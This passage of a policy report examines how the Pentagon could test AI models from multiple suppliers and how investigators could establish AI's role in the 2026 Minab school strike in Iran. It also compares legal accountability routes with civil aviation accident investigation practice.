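The number of AI suppliers on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks later grew from one to eight. This helps oversight because the Pentagon depends less on any one company, so it can insist on audit clauses and drop a supplier that refuses. Testers can also give several models the same questions and examine the cases where the answers differ. Matching answers are less informative, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

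It also makes more work. If each of the eight released a new model every two months, testers would receive 48 models a year. With 30 days to get each into service, they would have about four under test at any time. Each model would also need testing inside every platform that uses it.

Testers could keep up only by automating much of the work. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, told GAO that it runs leading models through a standard set of tests and tracks the results over time. A military version would need secret questions with known answers, drawn from real targeting work, and testers would have to replace the questions regularly in case they leaked. Such a test could run in a day, but a trial with analysts would take longer.

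Under a fixed deadline, if testers discover on day 28 that a model often turns "possible launcher" into "launcher", officials have to delay the model, restrict it or accept the fault. A contract can make delay or restriction easier by requiring that the previous model stay available until testers approve the new one. The Pentagon has eight suppliers, so it has less excuse for fielding a model that failed.

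## After a harmful strike, can investigators establish the AI's part?

When a strike kills civilians, investigators need the same logs and access as an auditor, and they also have to explain a particular event. The clearest recent case is the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Investigators with full access could probably work out what part AI played if units kept the records. Outsiders cannot do so yet, because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

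### What is known about Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least two missiles and at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, but a local prosecutor later put it at 156 in total.

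The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is strong. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he wasn't certain, KTNV reports. The military preliminarily found that US forces were probably responsible. Two people briefed on the finding told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). By June the United States had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

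News accounts disagree about AI's role in the Iran school strike. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the mistake to people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, says military investigators found that "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Neither account rests on a published document. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) says Maven helped to identify top-priority targets across the campaign, which makes its involvement in this strike plausible but does not show that it proposed the building. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It added that Claude, the language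 model then used with Maven, did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest.

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI, including Maven, had been "used to identify" the school as a target, Military Times reports. Central Command had already declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. The lawmakers' question is a little too narrow, because the Pentagon could truthfully answer no even if software had moved the site up the target list, matched it with a missile or written the summary that a commander read. The public still doesn't know which programs handled the site, whether any produced a false output about it, or what the officer who approved the strike saw.

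### Where the investigation stands

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. Nobody had ordered the third by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, while a US official said that a separate independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

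A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation. In April he submitted his findings to Central Command, which has held them since. The official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the witnesses said, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

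In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, though nobody had made a final decision. The Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike, according to a 22 November Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic. Trump had told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

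Congress has tried to force publication. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House version of the next defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days from the report's completion to send it to the Armed Services Committee. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so the 30 days would not begin while it says the investigation is continuing, a delay that a fixed calendar deadline would prevent.

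### Four explanations and the records that would separate them

Leaks have revealed part of what happened. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report from July, in which three sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the same report, a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the target list. Two of the sources said senior commanders gave that approval for the sake of speed. Analysts had been rushing to update thousands of records, starting with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces. Fixed sites such as the naval base came later, and many still had data more than ten years old when the bombing began.

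Reports differ on whether a person or software noticed the changes at the school. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged them in 2019, in a tool with no link to the official target database. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) attributes the discovery to a surveillance tool. The difference matters for judging the role of AI. If software spotted the changes by itself, it was correct, and the problem was the missing link between the two databases. The original entry should show who or what wrote it.

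An investigator would have to separate at least four explanations:

| Explanation | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date target data | The site's database entry, with its edit history and the dates of its images | An entry that already showed the school before the strike |
| Wrong model output | A saved output that calls the school military although its input showed a school, and a rerun that gives the same result | Complete logs showing that no model assessed the site, or that one labelled it correctly |
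| Correct warning ignored | The warning as it appeared on the screen, and the officer's approval with its time and reason | A log showing that the warning never reached the officer |
| Human error with no AI involved | A target file showing that people chose the site and set the coordinates themselves | Any model output in that file that people relied on |

Several of these could be true together. Suppose a language model correctly summarised the old record, describing the site as a naval facility. An investigator who reruns the model gets the same summary and may conclude that the software worked. The model did process its input correctly, but the summary was false because the record was. She therefore has to check whether the record matched what was actually at the site, as well as whether the summary matched the record.

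The last explanation is the hardest to confirm because investigators would have to show that no model was used. If the platform didn't record every use of a model, an empty log is weak evidence. Investigators also have to decide what counts as AI. Straight Arrow News describes MARS, one of the two databases involved, as powered by AI, so even if people picked a target from a list by hand, a model may have processed it.

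The reported "over-reliance" on AI is also ambiguous. Staff may have accepted a wrong output, which investigators could find in the saved output. They may have assumed that the software had checked how old the data were, which interviews and training records could show. Or they may have used software to produce more targets than they could verify, and the best evidence of that would be the number of targets each reviewer handled.

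A similar mistake happened in 1999, long before today's AI, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA located a Yugoslav military office at the wrong address. The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old site, and an intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the attack. This precedent makes a purely human explanation for Minab credible, but it remains only a possibility.

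### What it means to say that AI contributed

Investigators who say the AI contributed are claiming that without it the strike would not have happened, or would have been less likely. Lawyers call the first, stricter version the "but for" test. Logs can't record what would have happened without the AI, so investigators have to choose a comparison and argue for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that software let planners prepare 1,000 targets for the first day, when the same staff could have prepared only 200 without it. If the naval compound was 150th on their priority list, they would have struck it anyway. If it was 700th, they would not have reached it that day without the software, whose speed alone contributed to the strike even if all its outputs were correct. The planners' prewar priority list would help show which was true.

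Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Software can help make that comparison. So AI may have made the strike possible by speeding up work on the target list, while a different use of AI might have prevented it. A finding that "AI contributed" is of little use unless investigators say which alternative they compared with what happened.

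The "but for" test fails when two causes are each enough on their own, such as an old record and a separate model that both marked the school as military. Investigators then have to consider what would have happened with both removed, as an auditor does when replaying a nomination.

Showing that the AI contributed to a strike also doesn't show that anyone was at fault. On the speed comparison, the software contributed to all 800 additional strikes, including lawful ones. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. The answer depends on what people knew about the age and reliability of the data, which investigators can establish without explaining a model's weights.

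Figures from many strikes can give good reason to investigate, but they can't establish what caused any single mistake. Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm rose after the United States brought AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Project Maven began, which could account for some of the increase.

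### Who can be held to account, and for what

There are four main ways to hold someone to account after an attack, and each requires different proof:

| Route | What has to be proved | Does an honest mistake prevent a finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial of an individual | The person meant to attack civilians, or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive; some courts accept recklessness | Usually |
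| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and a superior with effective control knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | Usually, because there is then no crime to prevent or punish |
| State responsibility | The state's forces carried out the attack, and it broke an international obligation | Not if they skipped a feasible check |
| Discipline within the force | The service member failed in a duty they knew of or should have known of | Not if the mistake was careless |

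A criminal case is the hardest to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, held in its Galić judgment that recklessness towards civilians could be enough, though negligence could not. The United States and Iran have not joined the Rome Statute, so the court it created could probably act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction. American courts-martial could try American personnel.

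An officer who approves a record with the reported "out of date" warning knows that the record may be wrong, but he can't learn from the warning that there is a school on the site. The warning could support a charge of recklessness or neglect, but would not by itself prove that he intended to attack children. If most of the fixed targets carried the same warning, it would be even weaker evidence of what he thought about this one.

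An opaque system would make an officer's state of mind harder to prove. Suppose the screen had shown "naval facility, high confidence". A prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew the confidence score took no account of the image's age. If nobody can reconstruct how the software reached the score, or what he was told about it, he may deserve the benefit of the doubt. In the leaked account of Minab, however, the warnings were ordinary database flags. Central Command's secrecy, rather than the opacity of a model's weights, hides whether an officer saw one and approved the target anyway.

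Opacity also makes command responsibility harder to prove. A superior answers for crimes committed by people under his control, and software cannot commit a crime. If a subordinate honestly believed a false output, he has normally committed no crime for which the superior could answer. A commander who knew that a system often mislabelled schools and kept using it could still be guilty, but for his own decision rather than for a subordinate's crime.

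State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. Under a rule that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. This holds whether the error began with a person, a database or a model, and nobody has to identify the guilty officer or prove what he was thinking. But someone must still show that the attack broke the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) applies the customary duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Amnesty International has already concluded that the strike was unlawful because US forces failed to take all feasible precautions.

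That claim is strong on the public evidence. Recent images showed people in the courtyard, so checking them could well have revealed the mistake. The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, and the naval base could not move, which weakens any reply from the Pentagon that analysts had thousands of records to update first. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake, but that dispute matters less if commanders waived a check designed to catch this kind of error. Amnesty adds that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible, but a failure to do so would not cancel the attacker's duties.

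Even a sound claim against a state needs a court that can hear it, or a government willing to pay. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

Discipline requires less proof than a war crime conviction, since American military law punishes neglect of duty. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, saying they had not meant to hit a hospital. It published a redacted report about seven months after the attack, which shows that the Pentagon can release findings on a secret operation. The Pentagon has already held its findings on Minab for longer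 than that.

### The programme that was supposed to learn from mistakes

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm that included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train commands. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general released a review of how well the department was carrying out the plan. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

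Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on the programme and that the administration eliminated around 90 per cent of it. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled some posts. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress that the command is working to improve civilian protection, and it held a symposium on the subject in October. A symposium can spread good practice, but it can't replace a searchable database showing which tools nominated the targets in past mistakes.

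Section 1057 of the National Defense Authorization Act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties, but does not specifically require it to disclose whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing on human approval, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding this information to the report.

The proposal is sensible, but Congress would learn very little from a yes-or-no record of whether AI was involved. Suppose that AI plays some part in 9,000 of 10,000 strikes, and that 100 strikes harm civilians, 90 of them with AI. A journalist could truthfully report that AI was involved in 90 per cent of the harmful strikes, even though the rate of harm was one strike in 100 both with and without AI. The report to Congress would need figures for all strikes, along with the task that the AI performed, whether its output was correct, and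 whether people relied on it. Even then, strikes with and without AI could differ in other ways, for example if units used AI mainly for the most urgent targets.

A requirement to report would also give units a reason to keep the necessary records, since officers can't report a model's output that nobody saved. Klasing said that the military currently has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians.

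### What aviation investigators do differently

For decades, civil aviation has separated finding the causes of accidents from assigning blame, which courts and prosecutors handle separately. Under international rules known as Annex 13, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Investigators should complete a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. If they need longer, they should publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

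This approach works well when software is involved. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, the country's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a control program that relied on a single sensor, the lack of information about the program in pilots' manuals, and faulty maintenance. They did not have to choose between blaming the software and blaming people. A report on Minab could likewise list the old record, the unconnected note, the approval and any model involved as contributing factors.

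Independence matters most when a finding would embarrass the organisation under investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board neither runs nor regulates airlines, and it publishes its own reports. The general who investigated Minab came from outside Central Command, but the command that carried out the strike controls his report. The wider pressure on analysts is also worrying. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and DIA's director later lost his job, as Cohen recounts. An investigator who has seen this may hesitate to write that commanders ignored a warning.

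The same difficulty arose when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that the Army looked for facts rather than wrongdoing, much as aviation investigators do, and recommended no discipline. But the Army was investigating its own conduct, so its decision not to look for wrongdoing can seem like a way of avoiding blame. One wounded officer asked Congress for an outside investigation. The nearly 400-page report was heavily redacted and not public when CBS News obtained a copy, according to its article *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

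Publishing an investigation's findings lets people elsewhere correct the same fault. If the 2019 note about Minab was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database, the tool may also hold notes about other schools, and other commands could search for them. Outsiders can also challenge a published explanation, and Congress can ask whether anyone acted on the recommendations. Publication does not guarantee action, however. Indonesia released its preliminary report on the first 737 MAX crash within about a month, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

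Some features of the aviation model don't require independent investigators or published findings. Aircraft carry recorders that crews can't easily leave behind, and armed forces could build similar recording into a targeting platform whatever they decide to publish. Other features are harder to adopt. American investigators can't visit a school in Iran during a war, and publishing a full account of how Central Command chooses targets would help the people it targets.

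The US Air Force already handles part of this problem when it investigates its own crashes. One team promises witnesses confidentiality and looks only for ways to prevent another accident. A second gathers its own evidence for a public report that commanders can use for discipline. After a strike like the one on Minab, the first team could collect frank accounts of how staff used the software, and the second could establish who was responsible. Both should be independent of the command that carried out the strike, and the second should decide when to release its unclassified findings.
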